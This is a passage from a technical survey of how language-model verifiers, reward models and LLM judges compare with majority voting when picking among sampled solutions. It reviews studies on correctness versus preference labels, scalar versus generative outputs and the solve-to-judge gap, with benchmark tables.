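Shi and Jin treated the choice among answers as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each distinct answer is a machine, and each check is a play that returns 1 if the verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise. The rule's penalty guards against an average that is high by luck after only a few plays.

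A scalar verifier gives each solution one score, which counts as a single check. The penalty therefore becomes α × ln(N) / (Nₐ + 1), where Nₐ is the number of solutions that reached the answer.

α controls how much the vote matters. The rule picks the answer with the best average score when α is zero. At very high values, the penalty outweighs the scores, so the rule picks the most common answer, which has the smallest penalty. In the jacket example, it picks the common wrong answer, $44, once α is above about 4.1.

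Montgomery and colleagues set α to 0.5 after trying different values on separate problems. Shi and Jin used 0.1 for Heimdall, a stronger verifier that could check each solution many times, so its averages needed less correction.

The table gives the accuracy of each rule with 32 solutions per problem. LiveBench Math is a collection of recent mathematics questions.

| Selection rule | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
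|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

The scalar verifier was less accurate on its own than voting on all three mathematics tests, although it had been trained on correctness labels. Combining it with voting improved on plain voting on all three tests and took almost no extra compute. The improvements were small. A lead of 2.5 points on the 2025 AIME is less than one problem out of thirty, and the published error margins of about half a point account for the random choice of solutions but not for the choice of problems.

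### Equal-cost tests from 2026

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared majority voting with seven other ways of using extra tokens, matching the total number of tokens the model wrote. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters answered 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500. No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten of them the method did reliably worse.

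Most of these methods had the model plan, rewrite or debate its answers. One had the model write eight solutions and pick the best, without any training as a verifier. Mirzaei also took a majority vote over the same eight solutions, which makes this an unusually clean comparison.

| Model and test | Model picks | Majority vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
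| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The differences at 7 billion parameters could be due to chance. The gap narrowed because the larger model usually agreed with the vote, not because it had learned to correct the vote's mistakes. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model disagreed with the vote on 24 questions. When exactly one of them was right, the model was right only a third of the time. The smallest model picked the first solution on the list about three-quarters of the time.

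This is evidence against asking an untrained model for a quick choice, but not against written checks. The 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 2,282 tokens per GSM8K question. Eight solutions alone would take about 2,280, so the model wrote almost nothing when making its choice. Mirzaei suggests that training is what makes a verifier worth the compute, and cites other work in which a trained verifier of about this size beat the vote.

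In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a much more thorough kind of checking. Their system rewrites a solution as a series of steps, has language models judge each step, and declines to answer unless the solution passes. On 100 graduate science questions from GPQA, it generated an average of 44,761 tokens per question, about as many as eight ordinary solutions.

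The system answered 35% of the questions and got 87.6% of those right. Voting over eight solutions per question, restricted to the 35% of questions on which the solutions agreed most, got 82.9% right. The 4.8-point difference has a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the test does not show which method is better. Voting over 30 solutions, which used about one and a half times the system's total tokens, answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right.

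### Why more checks stop helping

A verifier does not keep improving as it writes more checks, though it should if compute were the whole explanation. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) examined why in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*. They had models repeatedly score their own solutions, 128 per problem, and measured how often an incorrect solution scored at least as high as a correct one.

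Suppose the scoring procedure gets a pair the wrong way round with probability p. This error rate splits into two parts:

p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging more checks makes the order of each pair more consistent, whether or not that order is right. For a pair misordered with probability p = 0.7, the two terms are 0.49 and 0.21. With enough checks, p may rise to 1, leaving a bias of 1 and no variance. The extra compute would then cause the pair to be misordered every time instead of 70% of the time.

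In the experiments, the variance generally fell as compute increased, while the bias fell at first and then levelled off. Buvanesh and colleagues estimated that, as compute grows, bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the remaining error. Their best method was still 14.3 points below oracle accuracy on average.

That method puts four solutions in one prompt, scores them together, and regroups them at random for each round. On competition mathematics and puzzles, it matched the best accuracy of other scoring methods with 17% to 41% less compute. On code, all the methods reached about the same peak accuracy. The way a verifier uses compute can therefore matter as well as the amount.

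*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) reports a similar result. It compares judging a whole solution up to 64 times with a procedure that splits the solution into parts, proposes possible errors and checks whether each is real. The second procedure was at least as good at rejecting wrong solutions at every token budget shown.

Iyengar showed that taking a majority verdict over many checks makes accepted solutions less reliable when it increases the acceptance of wrong solutions by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and each correct one passes a single check 95% of the time. Of the wrong solutions, 30% are convincing and pass a check 80% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. After one check, 77.6% of accepted solutions are correct. After many checks, the majority verdict accepts every correct solution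 and every convincing wrong one, so only 76.9% of accepted solutions are correct.

The judges in Iyengar's data met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were accepted as correct by at least six of the eight judges.

### Checking only the uncertain cases

The compute formula applies when a system checks every solution equally often, which many problems do not need. *CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that begins with two solutions and a low-compute check by an 8-billion-parameter model. If the answers agree and the check is favourable, the system writes no more solutions; otherwise it writes up to six more. A 14-billion-parameter model then checks at most four of the most promising candidates.

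Across five sets of mathematics and puzzle problems, this system averaged 85.13%, against 85.12% for a majority vote over 16 solutions. The system used 58.9% fewer tokens than voting, with tokens weighted by the size of the model that processed them. In a problem-by-problem comparison, which gives the larger test sets more weight, voting was 0.70 points ahead.

Some of the saving in compute came from generating fewer solutions rather than from better checking. A smaller version of the system scored 82.92%, while a simple early-stopping rule with no verifier scored 83.50% using less compute. The larger version's score was also not significantly different from that of a vote over eight solutions, which used only about 22% more compute.

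### When there is nothing to count

All these comparisons rely on answers that a program can match. Gupta and colleagues made their equal-compute comparison on GPQA because its answers are single letters. They noted that for AIME or MATH problems, equivalent answers would first have to be grouped together.

Proofs and prose cannot be grouped this way. Mirzaei points out that a set of summaries has no majority answer, so the practical alternative to a verifier may be picking one at random, which is much easier to beat than a majority vote.

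The low-compute scalar verifier would also lose the methods it mainly relies on, because weighted voting and pessimistic verification both work by grouping solutions with the same answer. Without groups, only best-of-N remains, and it scored 5.8 points below the vote on the 2025 AIME. Shi and Jin tried Heimdall on ten olympiad proofs, of which human experts judged two correct and eight flawed. It accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the flawed ones. Ten proofs are too few to estimate its accuracy, but voting could not have done this task with any amount of compute.

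## Labels and architecture compared one at a time

If training labels matter most, a verifier should improve when its developers replace preference labels with correctness labels and change nothing else. The architecture explanation, that written checks matter most, predicts an improvement when the verifier starts to write them and the labels stay the same.

Four studies are relevant to these predictions. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* trains scalar and generative verifiers on the same correctness labels. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) does the same with preference labels. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds one model that can judge with or without written reasoning. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has existing judges and scalar models choose from the same responses.

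| | Scalar output | Generative output |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | *Skywork-Reward*; Mahan and colleagues | Mahan and colleagues; Wu and colleagues; most of the judges in Zhou and colleagues |
| Correctness labels | *AceMath*; the scalar baseline in *Generative Verifiers*; *Rethinking Reward Models* | *Generative Verifiers*; Heimdall; *Rethinking Reward Models* |

All four studies compare models trained on the same type of label, so none isolates the effect of switching from preference to correctness labels. The best evidence of that effect is still the gap between the AceMath and Skywork reward models, which also differ in backbone and training problems.

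| Study | What the compared models share | What still differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Reward Models* | Backbone, training solutions, correctness labels | Training text, number of checks, fine-tuning settings | Best-of-N accuracy |
| Mahan and colleagues | Backbone, preference data | Training text, reading one response or two | Accuracy on pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | All parameters, nearly the whole prompt | Reinforcement learning for written reasoning only | Accuracy on pairs |
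| Zhou and colleagues | The responses to choose from | Size, backbone and most training data | Choice among ten responses |

### Both outputs on correctness labels

For its mathematics tests, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* builds both verifiers from the same 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter backbones. The training solutions come from PRM800K, in which human annotators marked every step, and a solution counts as correct only if all its steps are correct. Each verifier chooses among 16 solutions to each GSM8K or MATH problem.

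The generative verifier beat the scalar one. With the smaller backbone, the scalar verifier did worse than majority voting, even though it was trained on correctness labels. As with the Qwen team's process reward models, the labels penalise wrong steps, so they do not quite match a test of final answers. Both verifiers learned from the same labels, so this mismatch does not explain the gap between them.

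The study shows those results in a chart but gives exact figures for MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten answer options per question that covers 14 subjects, from mathematics and engineering to law and history. The researchers trained verifiers from a 14-billion-parameter backbone on about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions and tested them on 2,063 other questions, with 16 solutions to each. The figures are averages over five training runs.

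| Generator | Majority of 16 | Scalar, best-of-16 | Generative, best-of-16 | Generative lead | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 48.35% | 61.13% | 65.29% | 4.16 | 83.77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.51% | 67.96% | 70.06% | 2.10 | 84.23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.54% | 64.93% | 69.96% | 5.03 | 85.88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.01% | 61.93% | 64.59% | 2.66 | 73.18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.04% | 72.18% | 76.02% | 3.84 | 90.21% |

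The generative verifier did better than the scalar verifier with every generator, by 3.6 points on average. The scalar verifier still achieved 65% of the generative verifier's average gain over the vote, but it barely beat the vote with the strongest generator.

The generative verifier's lead over the scalar verifier also grew with the number of candidates. On solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was 0.8 points with two candidates and 5.0 with 16. On solutions from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, going from eight to 16 candidates lowered the scalar verifier's accuracy from 72.46% to 72.18% but raised the generative verifier's from 75.42% to 76.02%.

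The same verifiers also chose answers to graduate science, medical and legal questions they had not been trained on. The generative verifier again did better than the scalar one, with a clear advantage in medicine and law.

The two verifiers were fine-tuned with different settings, but this probably did not handicap the scalar verifier. The researchers first tried the generative verifier's settings on the scalar models, but performance fell by about 2%, so they switched to settings from earlier work on scalar models.

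The scalar verifier took 0.0005 seconds to score a solution. The generative verifier wrote ten checks of each solution and took 0.0571 seconds, about 114 times as long. The study does not compare the two on an equal budget. Because scalar scoring is so fast, most of any time saved by using it would have to be spent generating more candidates.

### Written checks with poor labels

The same study includes two process verifiers trained on step labels, one scalar and one generative. With the outcome verifiers, they allow a full two-by-two comparison of architecture (scalar or generative) and label type (whole solutions or steps). The table shows best-of-16 accuracy averaged over the five generators.

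| Labels | Scalar | Generative | Gain from generative output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solutions | 65.63% | 69.18% | 3.56 |
| Steps | 65.42% | 65.49% | 0.07 |

Both generative verifiers were trained on rationales from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and wrote ten checks per solution. But the one trained on step labels was no better than a scalar model. Writing out checks therefore doesn't by itself make a verifier better at picking correct solutions, even with a capable backbone.

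Part of the problem was that Llama 3.1 70B had labeled the steps automatically, so some labels were wrong. The researchers kept a rationale only if its verdicts agreed with those labels up to the first error. 28% of the rationales passed this filter, compared with 51% when the filter used whole-solution labels. Those that passed came disproportionately from short solutions, so the verifier was trained on few long ones.

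Step-by-step checking is also more likely to reject correct solutions when they are long. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps and rejects any solution with a rejected step. If its errors are independent, it accepts 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of correct ten-step solutions but only 0.98⁴⁰, or 45%, of correct 40-step solutions. It also rejects solutions that contain a mistake and later correct it.

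In the mathematics tests, where people had labeled the steps, the generative process verifier performed almost as well as the generative outcome verifier. The gain from writing a check therefore seems to depend on the verifier's labels, so the effects of labels and architecture may not simply add up.

### Both outputs on preference labels

Mahan and colleagues built all their models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One was an ordinary scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Another took both responses as input and immediately output the letter of the better one. A third generated a written comparison of the responses before outputting a letter.

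To train the third model, the researchers had it write rationales, then used DPO to make those that reached the labelled verdict more probable than those that did not. At test time, they took the majority verdict over 32 samples.

The models were trained separately on two sets of preference pairs. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 pairs on general instructions, while UltraInteract covers mathematics, code and logic. Held-out pairs from the same set tested each model on familiar data, and RewardBench tested it on unfamiliar data.

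| Training set and test | Scalar | Letter only | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, familiar pairs | 73–74% | 73–74% | 73.9% |
| UltraFeedback, all of RewardBench | Below 78.9% | 78.9% | 81.9% |
| UltraInteract, familiar pairs | About 94% | About 94% | 90.2% |
| UltraInteract, reasoning part of RewardBench | Below 50% | 70.8% | 87.2% |

On familiar pairs, written reasoning made no difference in one case and lowered the score by about four points in the other. It helped on unfamiliar pairs, most of all on reasoning tasks. A scalar model can evidently learn a dataset's patterns very well without learning a way of judging that works on other data.

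The letter-only model also beat the scalar model by more than 20 points on unfamiliar reasoning, without writing an explanation. But in *Generative Verifiers*, the direct Yes/No verifier was at most slightly better than the scalar one. The difference may be because the letter-only model reads both responses together and can compare them, while the direct verifier and both scalar models read one response at a time.

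The scalar model's result on RewardBench reasoning needs some caution, because accuracy below 50% suggests that the model relied on a cue that favored the rejected solutions. Wu and colleagues note that in RewardBench's mathematical pairs, the preferred solution often puts the final answer in a box, while the rejected one puts it after a heading. A model that had learned to give boxed answers lower scores would get most of these pairs wrong, regardless of its mathematical ability. In best-of-N, one generator usually writes all the candidates, so format would be a weaker cue to correctness and the gap might be much smaller.

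UltraInteract also makes preference and correctness labels harder to separate, because the preferred solution in a pair of solutions to a mathematics problem is probably the correct one in most cases. Training on reasoning pairs still did not make the scalar model a dependable judge of reasoning, so its failure weakens the strongest version of the label explanation.

### Choosing among ten responses

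Pair accuracy is only a proxy for selection, which Zhou and colleagues tested directly. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, code and instruction following. For each prompt, a generator wrote one response by always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding) and sampled nine more. The benchmark's score is

(judge accuracy − greedy accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − greedy accuracy)

This has the same form as the share-recovered formula but uses the greedy response as the baseline instead of the vote. A judge can therefore get a positive score on mathematics without beating the vote.

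| Judge or reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best scalar reward model (27B or smaller) | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| Five other judges, mostly 7B to 12B | −0.149 to 0.013 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

The two best judges scored about 0.06 higher than the best scalar model, but model size could easily account for that. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the scores of both Skywork-Critic and SFR-Judge by about 0.14, and the benchmark includes no scalar model larger than 27 billion parameters.

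Written reasoning cannot explain the top score either, because Skywork-Critic outputs only a verdict. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on the same dataset as the Skywork scalar models but scored well below the best scalar model in the test, so generative output showed no visible advantage at that size.

The averages also combine tasks with very different results. Judges helped most with instruction following, less with mathematics, and mostly made results worse on code. Zhou and colleagues also compared the judges with majority voting on GSM8K and MATH, and no judge reliably beat it.

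The large judges did best with weaker generators. On GSM8K solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, the vote was right on 90.8% of problems and the best scalar model on 90.4%, while Skywork-Critic 70B reached 91.4% and SFR-Judge 70B 93.7%. On MATH, only SFR-Judge 70B beat the vote by a meaningful margin, and only with small or medium-sized generators.

These results also took a lot of computation. The judges compared responses in pairs, and ten responses make 45 pairs. The researchers ran each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the response shown first, which made 90 judgements per prompt. Scoring responses one at a time took much less computation but gave worse results, because the judges gave many responses the top score.

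Zhou and colleagues also read critiques from more than 100 attempts to revise a response. Some judges gave high marks to easy-to-follow responses that contained mistakes, because they were easy to follow, and others criticized minor style issues in correct responses. A judge trained on preferences can evidently repeat those preferences in its critique, and the critique then does little to check whether the response is correct.

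### Written reasoning switched on and off

Wu and colleagues compare two kinds of verdict from the same model, so differences in size, backbone or training data cannot confound the comparison. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20,000 preference pairs, about 14,600 of them chat and 2,350 mathematics.

In its fast mode, the model reads two responses and gives its verdict, A or B, as the first token. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches it to slow mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering. The fast mode was trained with a version of the Bradley–Terry loss. The slow mode was then trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a verdict that matched the label, 0 for the other verdict and −1 for a badly formatted answer.

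The table gives accuracy on pairs from RM-Bench.

| Subject | 4B, fast | 4B, slow | 8B, fast | 8B, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.1% | 87.2% | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Code | 61.8% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 75.8% |
| Chat | 75.8% | 76.6% | 82.7% | 83.9% |
| Safety | 92.1% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 94.5% |

Written reasoning added about 14 points in mathematics at both sizes but only about one point in chat and safety. The architecture explanation predicts this pattern, since recalculating a step can expose an error in a solution but is little use for judging tone. The gain in mathematics was smaller on the harder JudgeBench test, where the 8-billion-parameter model went from 78.4% to 82.1%. Slow mode was slightly worse than fast mode on JudgeBench's knowledge questions.

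In slow mode, the larger model's written reasoning corrected 952 incorrect fast verdicts across RM-Bench but also overturned 331 correct ones.

The comparison's one remaining flaw is that only the slow mode received reinforcement learning. This stage barely changed the fast mode's accuracy, so it did not damage the baseline. It may still account for some of the slow mode's lead, which can't be checked because the researchers do not report the slow mode's accuracy after the first training stage alone.

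Wu and colleagues did not test best-of-N, but the Bradley–Terry calculation used earlier gives a rough estimate of how their scorers might perform on it. If two of eight candidates are correct, a scorer that is right on 75.7% of pairs would pick a correct one 51% of the time, and one that is right on 89.4% would do so 74% of the time. Comparing every pair of eight candidates takes 28 judgements. The larger model took 27 seconds per judgement in slow mode and 0.12 seconds in fast mode, so running all 28 one after another would take over 12 minutes in slow mode and about three seconds in fast mode.

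### Rationales as extra supervision

A generative verifier trained on rationales, as in *Generative Verifiers*, has more to learn from than a scalar verifier trained on the same labels. A right-or-wrong label carries at most one bit, so the labels on the 84,000 MMLU-Pro training solutions contain at most about 10 kilobytes of information.

The generative verifier in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* had both those marks and 171,780 rationales. If the rationales averaged 500 tokens each, they would total about 86 million tokens. Much of that text is only phrasing, but some may supply facts the verifier lacks. QwQ-32B, which wrote the rationales, has more than twice as many parameters as the verifier's backbone, so some of the 3.6-point lead may come from a stronger model's knowledge rather than from writing out a check of each solution.

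Another result from the study fits this account. Scalar verifiers trained on one MMLU-Pro subject at a time, with at most 500 questions, became much less accurate, while generative ones lost little accuracy and sometimes improved. This would happen if a verifier learned more from each rationale than from a mark, but also if the backbone could already check solutions and needed few examples to start doing so.

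Rationales from a stronger model do not always help. Mahan and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with rationales from different sources. This time, the model simply learned to imitate the rationales that reached the labelled verdict. In the middle two rows below, another model wrote the rationales for the first of three rounds, and the model being trained wrote them for the other two.

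| Source of the rationales | Familiar pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 67.4% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, then the model itself | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4, then the model itself | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 throughout | 62.6% | 70.5% |

Using GPT-4 throughout gave the worst result on familiar pairs and a worse result on RewardBench than using the model's own rationales. Mahan and colleagues suspect that a model learns poorly from reasoning it would not have produced itself.

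The way a model obtains its rationales can matter even more. In one version, the researchers revealed the preferred response and asked why it was better. After three rounds on UltraInteract, a model trained on these explanations scored 90.8% on familiar pairs, about the same as the DPO model's 90.2%. On RewardBench, it scored 58.2%, while the DPO model scored 79.2%. Both models had the same backbone and preference data, and both wrote out their reasoning, so the 21-point difference came from the rationales and the way the models learned from them.

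In *Generative Verifiers*, by contrast, rationales written with access to a reference solution improved the verifier. The prompt still asked the writer to grade the candidate solution, whereas a writer told to defend a given verdict can do so without checking anything.

If a model writes its own rationales and the label decides only which ones to reinforce, there is no stronger teacher, and the label is the only new information from outside. The DPO model of Mahan and colleagues and the slow mode of Wu and colleagues both learned this way, and both gained from written reasoning on unfamiliar tests. A stronger teacher therefore doesn't fully explain the gains from written reasoning, although the Qwen3 backbones had already learned to reason in writing before Wu and colleagues trained them.

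A scalar model can also close some of the gap with more labels. Skywork-Reward-V2 has a scalar version built on the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Wu and colleagues report that this version was trained on 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many as their own 20,000 pairs.

| Model built on Qwen3-8B | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast mode | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% |
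| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 93.7% | 82.6% | 73.4% | 83.2% |
| Slow mode | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% |

On average, the Skywork model closed 5.6 points of the 6.6-point gap between the fast and slow modes. On RM-Bench, where written reasoning had helped so much with mathematics, it closed only 2.3 points of a 7.9-point gap.

### An experiment that fills all four cells

None of these four studies fills the whole table of preference and correctness labels. An experiment that did so could run as follows:

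1. Choose one backbone and one set of mathematics problems, and sample several solutions to each problem from the same generator.
2. Form pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution, and label every pair twice. A judge who cannot see the reference answer picks the better solution, which gives the preference label. Comparison with the reference answer gives the correctness label.
3. Train one scalar verifier on each set of labels, using the Bradley–Terry loss for both.
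4. Train one generative verifier on each set. The backbone writes its own checks of single solutions, and training reinforces the checks that lead the labelled winner to score higher.
5. Have all four verifiers choose from the same new candidates by the same rule, and record the computation each one uses.

Both sets of labels cover the same pairs, so they differ only where the judge preferred the wrong solution. Using self-written checks prevents a stronger teacher from influencing the results, and scoring solutions one at a time removes the advantage of seeing two together.

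Let PS, PG, CS and CG be the four accuracies, where P and C stand for preference and correctness labels and S and G for scalar and generative output. Then

label effect = [(CS − PS) + (CG − PG)] / 2

output effect = [(PG − PS) + (CG − CS)] / 2

interaction = (CG − CS) − (PG − PS)

The first two effects are averages, and the interaction is the extra benefit of written checks when the labels record correctness. A positive interaction would mean that good labels and written checks make each other more useful, perhaps because a verifier trained on a judge's biases learns to write checks that justify them. A negative interaction would mean that each partly replaces the other, which might happen if careful checking made up for poor labels.

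On MMLU-Pro, nearly all of the improvement appeared only when the verifier had both whole-solution labels and a generative output. With whole-solution labels in place of C and step labels in place of P, the label effect is 1.95 points, the output effect is 1.81 and the interaction is 3.49. Without the interaction, labels and architecture would seem to matter about equally and independently.

The interaction is also the hardest of the three effects to measure. With 500 test problems and accuracies near 70%, each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. If the four errors were independent, the label and output effects would also have standard errors of about two points, but the interaction's would be about four, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many problems. Testing every verifier on the same problems would reduce these errors. Each verifier would also need several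 training runs, because two runs with identical labels can differ enough to look like an effect of the labels.

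## Whether a verifier must be able to solve the problem

AceMath-7B-RM has a mathematical backbone and the similarly sized Skywork chat model has a general one, which might explain most of the gap between them. On this view, a verifier picks correct solutions because its backbone could have solved the problems, and correctness labels and written checks mainly help it use that ability.

If this is right, a strong solver should judge well with little or no reward training, and a weak one should judge badly no matter how many labels it is trained on. A model should also rarely misjudge a problem it can solve.

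### A score without reward training

*Confidence as a Reward* turns an ordinary language model into a scorer without training it to judge. The model reads the problem and the candidate's reasoning, and the score is the average probability it gives to the tokens of the final answer. For an answer a of m tokens,

c(x, y) = (1/m) × Σᵢ p(aᵢ | x, reasoning, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1 to m

A model that predicts "20%" at the end of a derivation will give "12%" a low probability. It makes this prediction with the same skill it uses to write solutions.

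With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this confidence score picked the correct solution on 27.1% of RewardMATH problems. Prompting the same model to check each solution and answer Yes or No gave 16.6%, and asking it for a mark out of five gave 13.3%. With the 32-billion-parameter version, the confidence score reached 40.2%, higher than any chat reward model in the earlier RewardMATH table.

Models that were better at solving problems also tended to be better at scoring solutions. Across eight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, accuracy on MATH and accuracy on RewardMATH had a correlation of 0.83. With only eight models, this estimate is rough (the 95% interval is about 0.30 to 0.97), and models from the same family are not independent. Larger models are usually better at many things besides mathematics, so the correlation does not show that solving ability causes better scoring.

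The score can also be high for a wrong answer, because it depends on the candidate's own reasoning. If a solution to the jacket problem adds the two discounts and multiplies $80 by 0.55, a competent model will give the resulting wrong answer, $44, a high probability. On MATH500, choosing the solution with the highest confidence out of 16 was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 78.2% for majority voting. Weighting the votes by confidence raised majority voting's accuracy to 79.2%.

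Reward training improves verification a good deal even when solving ability is equal. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and AceMath-7B-Instruct both solve about 83.1% of MATH. Scoring solutions by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's confidence gave 38.5% on RewardMATH, while the AceMath reward model built from AceMath-7B-Instruct reached 57.8%. The training labels may have drawn out an existing ability, much of which confidence scoring did not use.

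### What more data did not teach small models

AceMath trained reward models from general Qwen2.5 backbones with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using the same correctness labels, and tracked their accuracy during training. On GSM8K, models of every size improved steadily. On harder sets such as Minerva Math, MMLU STEM and OlympiadBench, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved, but those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion hardly did, however much data they were trained on.

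This is good evidence that labels cannot make up for a weak backbone. It is weaker evidence that small verifiers fail because they can't solve the problems, since a small model might also be unable to learn a complicated scoring rule.

Comparing subjects helps address that objection. The table shows how much accuracy rose from the 7-billion- to the 72-billion-parameter AceMath models, for both the models that write solutions and the reward models built from them.

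| Problem set | Gain in solving | Gain in selecting (best-of-8) |
|---|---|---|
| College Math | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| MATH (MATH500 for selecting) | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| GaoKao 2023 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Minerva Math | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| MMLU STEM | 10.1 | 6.2 |

The increase in size was the same in every row, yet the reward model gained most where the solver gained most. A lack of room for improvement could explain the low gains on GSM8K, but not those on College Math, where both models had plenty of room. Although the pattern comes from only seven benchmarks and MMLU STEM influences it heavily, greater capacity alone would not obviously produce it.

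### Misjudging problems the model can solve

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, tested generative reward models on both tasks. Each model solved a set of problems and also judged pairs of responses to them, one correct and one incorrect. Their measure of the solve-to-judge gap is

gap = P(wrong verdict | the model solves the problem)

A model that could reliably solve the problems and made full use of that ability would have a gap of zero, and one that guessed would have a gap of 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had an average gap of 37.3% over pairs from MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The smallest average gap among the 12 models in the initial analysis was 13.9%.

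In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached this answer when asked to solve the problem. When asked to judge responses, it praised one that halved the 4 and arrived at (2, 2), and it criticised the correct one.

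The published figures also make it possible to estimate how well a model judges problems it does not solve. On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 66.0% of the problems, judged 66.8% of the pairs correctly and had a gap of 33.7%. If all three figures cover the same questions, its accuracy u on unsolved problems satisfies

66.8 = 0.660 × 66.3 + 0.340 × u

which gives u = 67.8%. The same calculation gives the other figures for unsolved problems below.

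| Judging accuracy | 7B, solved | 7B, unsolved | 32B, solved | 32B, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 66.3% | 67.8% | 74.7% | 68.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.3% | 57.4% | 75.5% | 58.7% |
| GPQA | 55.5% | 48.9% | 62.7% | 50.8% |

On MATH, the smaller model judged problems it had solved no better than those it had not. The larger model did 7 to 17 points better on problems it had solved. Both models were well above chance on MATH problems they had not solved, so a judge can sometimes recognise the better solution without being able to produce it. On GPQA questions they had not solved, both were close to chance.

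If one successful attempt counts as solving a problem, the gap overstates how often a model fails to use an ability it has. Suppose a model solves each problem in a group 60% of the time, judges by solving the problem again, and guesses when the second attempt is wrong. It will misjudge 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the problems it solved the first time, even though it has used its full ability.

To narrow the gap, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 20,000 pairs. The model had to write its own solution before judging, and it earned a reward of 0.5 for a correct solution and another 0.5 for a correct verdict. For tasks such as creative writing, which have no reference answer, a separate chat reward model scored the solution. The researchers also tried each half of the reward alone. The table's last column covers Frick and colleagues' pairs with checkable answers.

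| Reward | Solve-to-judge gap | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Correct solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Correct verdict only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding both the solution and the verdict cut the gap by 16.2 points, and average accuracy over four reward-model benchmarks rose from about 67% to 72.7%. Rewarding only the solution made judging worse, which we would not expect if judging depended only on the ability to solve the problem. But adding the solution reward to the verdict reward helped, so solving does seem to improve judging once training also encourages the model to use its own answer when it judges.

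### Training to solve and training to verify

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated solving from verifying by training two copies of each model, one to solve mathematics problems and the other to judge its own answers. Both copies were trained with the same problem set, reinforcement-learning method and number of steps. Every copy then judged solutions written by a different model. The last two columns give solving accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

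| Backbone | Judging, untrained | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to verify | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
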